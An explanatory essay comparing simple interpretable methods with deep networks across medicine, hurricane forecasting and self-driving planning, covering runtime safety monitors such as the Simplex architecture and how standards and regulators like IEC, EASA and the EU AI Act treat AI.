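Even when the AUROCs are similar, the explanation may not match the black box case by case. Across the study's 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap in AUROC to interactions between inputs, which separate curves cannot show. So the explanation leaves out what makes the black box more accurate than the GAM, whose curves are the whole model.

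The choice of explanation tool matters too. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested such tools on a readable model, so the researchers could check the explanations against the model itself. LIME identified only about six of the ten most important inputs. Quality scores for explanations don't always reveal such failures. In tests by Selbæk and Hammer, two common measures scored a deliberately damaged explanation higher than the original about two-thirds of the time.

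### Gaming a published rule

Anyone who can read a rule may be able to game it. A nurse who knows that 25 breaths a minute scores 3 points on NEWS2 and prompts an urgent review could write down 24 to avoid the extra work. But the published threshold also helps auditors, who can look for wards that record suspiciously many 24s and few 25s.

How easily people can game a rule depends on its inputs. The three-rule list for predicting rearrest uses only age, sex and prior offences, so a defendant who read it would have little to manipulate. A score based on a defendant's own answers to a questionnaire would be much easier to influence. But when a score relies on facts that people can't change, they can't lower it by reforming. Most of TIGER's inputs are fixed, such as a prisoner's age at first arrest, and it leaves out the classes and treatment that prisoners complete, so prisoners can't use these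 to lower their score, even if they have reformed.

Keeping a model secret offers little protection if people can query it freely. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that captured about 98% of the variation in the stroke models' predictions just by querying the models. Secrecy works better for a score like COMPAS, because a prisoner can't request thousands of trial scores.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a compromise for companies that want to stop rivals from copying their models. The company gives a true reason for each refusal but reveals as little of the rule as possible. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old that it rejects applicants who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, but it hides that the lender also rejects older people who earn that little. The applicant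 might wait until she turns 21, apply again with the same income and get another refusal. A reason chosen to protect the rule can therefore mislead people about what they need to change.

Courts could also show the full model only to the people who need to check it. The New York Times article proposes that defence lawyers receive such models under a protective order, a court order that forbids them to share the details. A lawyer for someone like Rodríguez could then test the effect of a wrong input without making the model public.

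## Where do simple methods fall short, and can they guard a deep network there?

Simple methods do worst on raw images, sound and text, where a computer must learn useful features before any rule can use them. They have also fallen behind in weather forecasting, where avoiding deep learning would now mean less warning of dangerous storms. In driving, hand-written rules still compete with deep networks at choosing a path, but only after a network has located the other road users. A simple monitor can make a deep network safer if designers can write down what counts as danger and the system has a safe state to fall back on.

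### Why rules fail on raw images, sound and text

In a table of patients, the breathing-rate column always holds a breathing rate, so a rule such as "above 24" means the same thing in every row. A pixel has no fixed meaning, because it might show a pedestrian's coat in one photograph and the road behind her in the next. If the camera turns slightly, almost every pixel changes even though the scene is the same.

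Logistic regression and GAMs add up a separate contribution from each input, which doesn't help to find a pedestrian in an image. A pedestrian may be brighter than the surroundings, as with a white coat at night, or darker, as with a dark coat in snow, so detection depends on the pattern across many pixels rather than the brightness of any one. A small tree can tell handwritten 0s from 1s only because someone has already centred the digits. The middle pixel is then usually blank in a 0 and inked in a 1, so it has a consistent meaning, like a column in a table.

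Simple methods have similar trouble with sound and text. A word takes up more of a recording when someone says it slowly. In a doctor's notes, "chest pain" is a warning sign, but "no chest pain since Tuesday" is reassuring. A programmer can add an exception for "no", then others for "denies" and "has resolved", but doctors will keep finding new ways to write that a patient has no chest pain.

Engineers spent decades designing image features by hand, such as counts of the edges running in each direction, and feeding them to simpler classifiers. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories. The best entry with hand-designed features missed the right category 26.2% of the time. A deep network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, which learned its own features, missed it 15.3% of the time. Almost everyone in the field soon switched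 to deep learning.

### Image models that people can partly read

For images, Rudin recommends models in which a deep network learns the features and only the last step is readable. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2019. It converts each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with stored patches from training photographs, called prototypes. It then multiplies the strength of each match by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if a bird matches a woodpecker's red crown with a strength of 4 and its barred wing with a strength of 3, and the weights are 1.2 and 1, the score for woodpecker is 7.8.

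On a standard set of bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was built from. A birdwatcher can judge whether the matched patches look sensible, but the network's measure of similarity may differ from the birdwatcher's. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that noise or image compression that people barely notice can greatly change the matches.

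AsymMirai (2024), also from Rudin's group, applies the idea to breast cancer. It simplifies Mirai, a deep network that predicts from a mammogram whether a patient will develop cancer in the next five years. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's learned features but bases its prediction only on where the left and right breasts differ most, so a radiologist can see which tissue raised the score. In tests on mammograms from 81,824 patients, its AUROC was 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai.

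A loss of 0.05 in AUROC is larger than the usual gap between a GAM and boosted trees on tabular data. AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUROC of 0.92, among patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue year after year. That group had only 183 people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, a hospital could rely on AsymMirai for such patients and use Mirai for the rest.

### Hurricanes

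Traditional weather models are classical methods that take numerical data and use supercomputers to solve the long-known equations governing the atmosphere. A physicist can read each equation, but nobody can follow the vast number of calculations behind a forecast. Choosing a physics-based model over a deep network therefore doesn't give a forecaster a readable or formally verified system.

Google DeepMind's network has become the most accurate publicly available model for predicting hurricane tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) compares forecasts for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted the storms' tracks better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), by as much as 30% five days ahead. The figures come from James Franklin, a former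 NHC branch chief who also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model.

The official forecasts also used AI. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the blends its forecasters consult. A forecaster who used no AI would probably trail DeepMind's model by more than the NHC does.

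Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) compares the network more directly with older models, using storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the network's three-day forecasts were as accurate as the older models' two-day forecasts, and an extra day matters when a city has to evacuate. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and it came ashore there, near Destin.

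The network has a smaller lead in predicting a storm's strength. By September 2026 it had only matched the official forecasts, and a blend called HCCA had done best. HCCA combines the best-performing models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. The European weather centre's AI model was worse at predicting strength than assuming typical values for past storms. Its developers added a light correction to the single-run version, which cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. So a simple method can improve a forecast by correcting or combining the outputs of complex models.

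Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes between forecasts. DeepMind's predicted track for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, jumped back and forth between updates, while the official track shifted steadily east. DeepMind's average error was lower, but Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation every six hours.

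Nobody fully understands why the network works so well. DeepMind's model uses a grid with squares 28 kilometres wide, although scientists had assumed that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail. Google DeepMind calls the reason for its success an open research question. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that relying on the model makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". Its opacity is a real drawback, but ignoring the best available track would be worse for people in a storm's path.

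### Does physics still win on record-breaking weather?

A network learns from past weather, so it might fail on weather unlike any in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on temperatures and wind speeds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their place and month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, though one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places.

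Most of the networks predicted temperature better overall than the leading European physics-based model. But for record-breaking events, the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every forecast range. The networks underestimated record heat, and the further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that warning services should not yet rely on such networks alone.

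Later studies argue that much of this gap came from comparing different kinds of forecast. These networks were trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. The network predicts 39°C and appears to miss the possible record. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it might show 42°C.

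The ranking of the models also depends on how forecasts are scored. Someone who predicted a record every day would never miss one, so judging forecasts only on days with records rewards exaggeration. Zhang and colleagues knew this and also checked cases in which a model had predicted a record, where the physics-based model again did better. But in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, found that the physics-based model tended to do better when only actual records counted, while the networks generally did better on measures that also penalised false alarms.

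Neither approach to evaluation is neutral. One of the measures that favoured the networks penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A service that issues heat warnings might want misses penalised more heavily, since a missed heatwave can kill people and a false alarm mostly wastes money. Biegert and colleagues traced most of the difference to calibration, which users can often correct. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's forecasts before comparing them and found the networks' forecasts more informative in most settings, including for record-breaking events.

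The fairest test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google's AI ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. It also tests a simple correction that adjusts the average and spread of the physics-based forecasts. The correction uses a formula that a person can read, with six coefficients for each place and lead time.

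| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast | Improvement in record probabilities at three days | Records observed per record predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The physics-based ensemble missed about four in ten heat records completely. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded all of its forecasts, even those made 12 hours ahead. The six-coefficient formula removed most of these misses but predicted too many records. The networks caught about as many records as the formula without overpredicting them. The simple correction therefore made up much of the physics-based model's shortfall, though less than switching to a network did.

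The result depends partly on which temperatures the forecasts are compared with. The figures above use the European centre's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. Against an older reconstruction of past weather, the physics-based ensemble sometimes beat the networks on records. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for station records were 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, while 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

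Physics-based models therefore no longer have a general advantage on record heat, although the ensemble study covers only one year and doesn't test wind, cold or rain. Weather services still can't discard them, because most networks start from a physics-based estimate of the current weather, and much of the data they learn from came from physics-based models. The NHC's practice of consulting both kinds of model fits this evidence better than a rule that favours either one.

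### Driving

A driverless car has to find other road users before it can decide how to avoid them. Finding them in raw camera images needs deep learning. Deciding how to avoid them starts from a map and a list of positions, sizes and speeds, which is much closer to a table of data.

In 2023 a mostly rule-based planner won a contest on the second task. nuPlan, the benchmark behind the contest, recreates recorded traffic in a simulator and lets the planner steer. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the winner as extremely simple. Its rule-based core, PDM-Closed, works in four steps:

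1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes to follow.
2. It proposes 15 paths, combining five speeds with three positions: the lane's centre and 1 metre to either side.
3. It simulates each path, assuming that everyone else keeps moving at the same speed and in the same direction.
4. It scores the paths for safety, progress and comfort and takes the best.

The winning entry also had a learned component. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) lists the entry as rule-based with machine learning refinement and gives it an overall score of 0.895, against 0.875 for the runner-up, which combined a network with an optimiser. But the winner drove just as well without its learned component. When the planner controls the simulated car among traffic that reacts to it, PDM-Closed scores 92.12 out of 100 alone and 92.11 with the learned component.

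Several planners have since beaten it. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores below. A planner scores zero on any scene where it makes a serious error, such as causing a collision. The last column covers a harder set of unusual scenes, with crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.12 | 41.23 |
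| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with rules added | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* combined | 94.18 | 54.10 |

GIGAFLOW learned entirely by driving against copies of itself in simulation, without any of the benchmark's recordings. Its score shows that a planner can now beat the 2023 winner on ordinary scenes without rules. Adding rules still helps many networks. For example, FlowDrive gained almost 8 points. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that another newer planner, RAD, also significantly outperforms PDM-Closed. The paper attributes PDM-Closed's weakness in unusual scenes partly to its fixed choice of lanes, which the planner can't revise when something blocks the way.

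The benchmark may also have favored the rule-based planner. In the standard simulation, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. PDM-Closed extends the same formula, so it was driving among cars that behaved much as it did. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the nearby cars with ones controlled by a network trained to drive more like humans.

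On difficult scenes, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.19 to 67.33, while that of a learned planner, Diffusion Planner, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed slightly ahead, 90.62 to 88.46. The new traffic could favour learned planners in turn, since a diffusion network controls both the cars and Diffusion Planner. But Peng and colleagues found that the new traffic's range of movements and near misses was closer to real traffic than the formula's. Rules seem to be good enough for routine driving and weaker when drivers have to negotiate with each other.

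### The Simplex architecture

Mosaic suggests that simple methods can also check a complex planner's decisions rather than replace it. The classic design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions. A simple, verified controller can always bring the system to safety from within a known range of situations, and a switching rule hands control to it before the system leaves that range. The switching rule and the simple controller together form a runtime monitor.

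Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a backup based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The complex part can also be a deep network, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how that part works. Engineers have to prove only that the switch happens in time and that the simple controller then keeps the system safe.

Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller brakes in a straight line at 6 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the braking rate, the car needs

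distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The monitor therefore has to take over while the gap is at least 43.3 metres. If it checks the gap ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the threshold has to be 45.3 metres. If the sensor can also overstate the gap by up to 2 metres, the threshold rises to 47.3 metres.

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres to stop. On a dry road, if the obstacle is another car moving at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s², that car would travel 25 metres before stopping, so the gap can shrink to 18.3 metres before the monitor has to act. A very cautious designer could always assume a wet road and a stationary obstacle, but the car would then brake constantly in ordinary traffic, annoy its passengers and risk being hit from behind.

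### How much risk a monitor removes

Two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how a very simple monitor avoids this problem. A perfect monitor never fails, so an accident requires the network to fail and the monitor to be imperfect. Whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on the situation, so a difficult case can't make it more likely to be imperfect.

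Suppose tests show that a network fails dangerously in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the monitor has any flaw. The chance of an accident in an emergency is then at most 1 in 100,000, even if a flawed monitor always fails when the network does. Engineers can plausibly be 99% sure that a few lines of checked code are perfect, but they could hardly be that sure about a network with millions of parameters. The calculation requires the monitor's sensors and assumptions, as well as its code, to be right.

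Mosaic provides some experimental evidence by running two planners side by side, PDM-Closed and the partly learned FlowDrive*. A shared check rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming other road users keep moving as they are. A scoring formula then picks the better of the remaining paths. If the check rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

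Mosaic caused 16 collisions in 1,118 ordinary scenes with this check and 40 without any check. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each caused 25 with their own built-in checks, which applied only at low speeds and braked half as hard. With the shared check, PDM-Closed caused 17 and FlowDrive* caused 15. Combining the planners did not reduce collisions, though it improved the driving in other ways.

Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. No planner could have avoided ten of them, because the car started in or just before a crash, or the recording contained objects that appeared from nowhere. In two others, the benchmark attributed the collision to the wrong car. The last four came from sensor noise or from the assumption that everyone keeps moving as they are. If the ten unavoidable collisions also happened without the check, it prevented 24 of the other 30.

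The check rarely interfered, rejecting both paths in only 197 of 166,806 time steps. It is a readable rule, but nobody has formally verified it, and the tests took place in a simulator. Le Large and colleagues deliberately kept the check simple for their study and expect a real car to need a stronger one.

### Monitors in service

The US Air Force has used a similar design on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape maneuver at that moment. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

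Its designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions third. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted low flying without good reason. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

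Some carmakers now pair a network with a classical system. Nvidia's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a large network to turn camera images into driving decisions and runs a classical system alongside it as a safety guardrail. The benefit depends on how often both miss the same hazard, which is much harder to establish for a car in traffic than for an aircraft above mapped terrain.

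### What a monitor needs

A monitor can't prevent a collision with an object that is missing from its data. If the car's monitor gets its distances from the same network that failed to detect a pedestrian, it will calculate the stopping distance correctly and still let the car hit her. A separate radar or laser scanner can measure distance without recognising the object. But it may not be able to tell a drifting plastic bag from a child, so the car will either brake for both or need a network to distinguish them. The F-16's task is easier because the ground is fixed and already mapped.

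Designers may be tempted to weaken a monitor to avoid false alarms. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking unnecessarily. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

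The system also needs a safe state that it can reach in time. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Hurricane forecasting has no comparable safe state. Ordering everyone on the coast to leave whenever the models disagree would be costly, and people would soon stop listening. Falling back on a physics-based forecast would often mean using a less accurate track. Forecasters can check a network's output against other models and satellite images, but that takes expert judgement, which no one has reduced to a rule for when to switch.

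Finally, a simple monitor can enforce a limit only if someone can write that limit down. Stopping distance can be calculated with a one-line formula, but no formula separates a tumour from healthy tissue. A simple program could check that a mammogram is sharp and shows the correct breast before a network analyses it, but it couldn't check the network's diagnosis. Some limits that can be written down cover only part of the danger. For example, a monitor that caps an insulin pump at 10 units an hour would still let a network give 9 to a patient who needs 2.

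## Do safety standards and regulators ask for the simplest adequate method?

None of the main rules for industrial equipment, railways, aircraft or high-risk AI in the European Union requires designers to use the simplest adequate method. Two older engineering standards discourage one use of AI. Under newer guidance, organisations should justify using AI at all. European regulators accept complex models if developers supply enough evidence. That evidence is easier to produce for simple models, which can give them an advantage.

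### Standards that discourage AI

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A shutdown system that rarely has to act must fail in fewer than 1 in 10 emergencies at SIL 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Tables in the standard show which software techniques it recommends at each level.

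The 2010 edition marks AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices. The entry's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table about software architecture, so it seems to concern programs that use AI to respond to faults while the system is running. The post treats this as advice against AI in general, but the entry doesn't clearly cover other uses, such as a network that recognises pedestrians.

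Designers can still use a technique that IEC 61508 marks "not recommended" if they explain why in the safety plan and the assessor agrees. The standard is also voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. EN 50128 (2011), the European railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, has a similar entry on AI for fault correction.

Machine learning is harder to fit to the rest of IEC 61508, which assumes that engineers write software to a specification. For example, the standard includes tests that run every branch of a program at least once. For a decision tree with five leaves, this takes at least five tests, which together apply every rule. A neural network does much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test can run almost all of its code and reveal very little about how it will respond to other inputs.

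*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022), from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standards, criticized IEC 61508 for having no usable guidance on AI. In 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report, TR 5469, to help fill the gap. It offers information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it in full.

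TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I systems under existing safety standards. Class II systems need additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III systems, no known methods are enough.

Under this scheme, a linear formula whose weights an engineer sets by hand can belong to Class I. A model that learned its weights from data can also qualify if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. A risk score with five whole-number weights might pass this test, while deep networks are more likely to belong to Class II or III. Developers who choose the readable model may therefore not need a new kind of safety argument.

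Using a decision tree doesn't guarantee this advantage. TR 5469 warns that the trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications, and it suggests searching for optimal trees as one way to keep them small.

The scheme's requirements also depend on what the AI does. Suppose a network steers a car, and a simple monitor brakes when a collision is near. The network isn't part of the safety system, but if it steers badly, the monitor has to brake more often. TR 5469 treats this as an indirect effect on safety, so the designers would still need suitable methods for the network, which don't exist if it is Class III. They could ignore the network's class only if the network had no effect on safety, like one that chooses music and runs in isolation from the car's controls.

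The IEC's position may change. TR 5469 notes that the entry on AI for fault correction is under review for future editions of IEC 61508. ISO and the IEC have also been working on a follow-up, TS 22440, meant to turn the report's advice into requirements.

### Guidance that asks for a reason to use AI

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, from seven countries in total, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA was one of the lead agencies. The document gives voluntary advice on using AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals.

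The agencies advise operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to something newer and more complex, and to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety. This comes close to recommending the least capable system that is sufficient, but an established technology isn't necessarily readable or formally verified. For example, if a factory had used boosted trees for years to predict which machines will fail, they would count as established, although nobody can follow how they work.

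The agencies' example omits this comparison. In it, a fictional company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and reduce maintenance costs by 15%. The company lists the data it needs and says that false alarms must be rare. But its stated goal is already to install an AI system, and it never considers whether regular inspections or a simple temperature limit could achieve the same results.

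The advice is firmer on large language models, which the agencies say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, mainly because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise against letting any AI actively control equipment without a person involved. They focus their advice on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise more complex safety problems than traditional statistics and hand-written control logic.

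When operators use AI, the agencies want them to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a water plant might let a neural network set the chlorine dose but switch to a fixed formula whenever the measured level leaves a safe range. The plant would have to maintain both systems and keep its staff in practice with the older one. The agencies warn that workers who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

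The agencies only mildly support interpretable models. They suggest that operators explore either these models or tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, "where possible". Rudin would object to treating the two as interchangeable, because a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent how the model works. The agencies say it is an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for industrial control.

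UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, applies a similar principle to AI in general. Under the Recommendation, people should justify both the decision to use AI and the choice of method. The method should be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights and have a sound scientific basis. The use of AI should not go beyond what is necessary to achieve that aim.

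This is the broadest of these principles, but it isn't legally binding, and it doesn't always favour the simpler method. For example, a hospital that wants to find patients who are about to deteriorate could argue that a deep network is necessary because a points score misses too many of them. Someone who thought the score was good enough would conclude from the same principle that the network is unnecessary.

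### Aviation rules that accept AI with evidence

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) argued that asking how to introduce AI with enough evidence is more useful than asking whether to use it. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA divides AI into four levels by how people and the system share the work.

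| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | Sorting stored sensor data |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide | Suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under human oversight | Changing course while the pilot can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Flying a drone with nobody supervising |

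These levels measure how much authority people give the AI, not how complicated it is. A short list of rules that steers a drone on its own has more authority than a huge neural network that suggests radio frequencies.

Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network's weights, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains EASA's alternative, which is to examine what the system learned from and the conditions in which it will operate.

 

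*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) is a blog post about the concept paper on AI that EASA released in June 2026.

Suppose a company wants approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images and guides the pilot towards it. The company would have to supply several kinds of evidence:

1. It defines where the network will work, for example in daylight, at certain distances and on paved runways.
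2. It shows that its training images are correctly labelled and represent all of those conditions.
3. It tests the network on new images to show that it still works on runways it has never seen, and in difficult cases such as glare or a dirty lens.
4. It connects the error rate to the aircraft's overall safety assessment and explains what the pilot should do when the network is wrong.
5. It monitors the network in service for declining accuracy and unexpected behaviour.

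EASA doesn't require applicants to show that no simpler method would work. But in a March 2024 concept paper, it observed that aviation's strict safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. These systems are classical, but a large one can still be hard to read or verify.

EASA's approach to software tools could also help simple methods. If someone fully and independently checks an AI tool's output, the tool itself may not need approval. For instance, an engineer could use a neural network to build a small decision tree, as VIPER does, and then verify every leaf.

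Another EASA proposal could instead help complex systems. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to lower the required level of assurance by one step for AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. A complex system that prevents many accidents could then need less evidence than its risks alone would require.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works with them (Levels 1 and 2). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that it was due in 2026, but EASA had not published it by September.

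The June 2026 concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, is also only a draft. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the earlier guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as certain AI used in policing, hiring or running electricity networks. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, and provide instructions that describe each system's accuracy, limitations and known risks.

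The Act doesn't require an interpretable model or prefer one type of model to another. The developer of a black-box model can try to comply by supplying clear instructions, reliable risk estimates and post-hoc explanations. The Act also leaves room for disagreement about how much transparency is enough. A user might know that a score of 95 means high risk and what to do about it, without knowing how the network calculated it.

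In the EU, people affected by some high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right might have helped someone like Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with a faulty COMPAS score, but it doesn't guarantee access to the full formula.

The Act's preamble does exclude some simple systems, those that only follow rules written entirely by people. A hospital program that adds up NEWS2 points would probably fall outside the Act because experts set the points. A scorecard that looks the same could fall inside it if a computer learned the points from patient data, even though people could read it just as easily.

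Developers have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval to a set of changes in June 2026. The changes took effect in July. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as policing and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Aviation follows a separate route, in which EASA works the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

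Even when these duties apply, they will require less than Rudin's weaker proposal, which calls for a comparison with interpretable methods. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices and the reasons for them. A developer could meet that requirement by explaining why it chose a deep network, without building a scorecard or a GAM for comparison.

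## Should the least capable sufficient system be a general rule?

Chemical engineers, programmers and AI researchers have all argued for using no more power than a task needs. Choosing the simpler of two systems that perform equally well is almost always good advice. Giving up accuracy for simplicity is harder to defend as a general rule, because it is worthwhile only if the more complex system is likely enough to have a serious hidden fault, and designers rarely know how likely that is.

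### Where the idea comes from

In computer security, the best-known version of this rule is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommend giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. For example, an airline might let a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers he can name but not print the whole passenger list, so a thief who stole his password couldn't print it either.

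Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend keeping the design small and simple, which they call economy of mechanism. A flaw that lets intruders in doesn't show up in normal use, so people have to look for it by reading the code line by line, and they can do that only if the design is small. This principle is separate from least privilege, which minimises what a system may do. A giant neural network with access to a single file would satisfy least privilege but not economy of mechanism.

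In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, the disaster inspired Trevor Kletz's lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, wanted engineers to minimise the hazard itself, by storing less dangerous material or running a process at lower pressure, before adding valves and alarms to control it.

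Dennis Hendershot's *Inherently Safer Design* (AIChE, 2012) quotes Kletz as suggesting only that "we make a low inventory one of our aims", rather than proposing a ban. Hendershot adds that some hazards can't be removed because they make a product useful. Petrol, for instance, has to burn. Deep learning has a similar problem, since the flexibility that lets a network find a pedestrian in an image also lets it learn misleading patterns.

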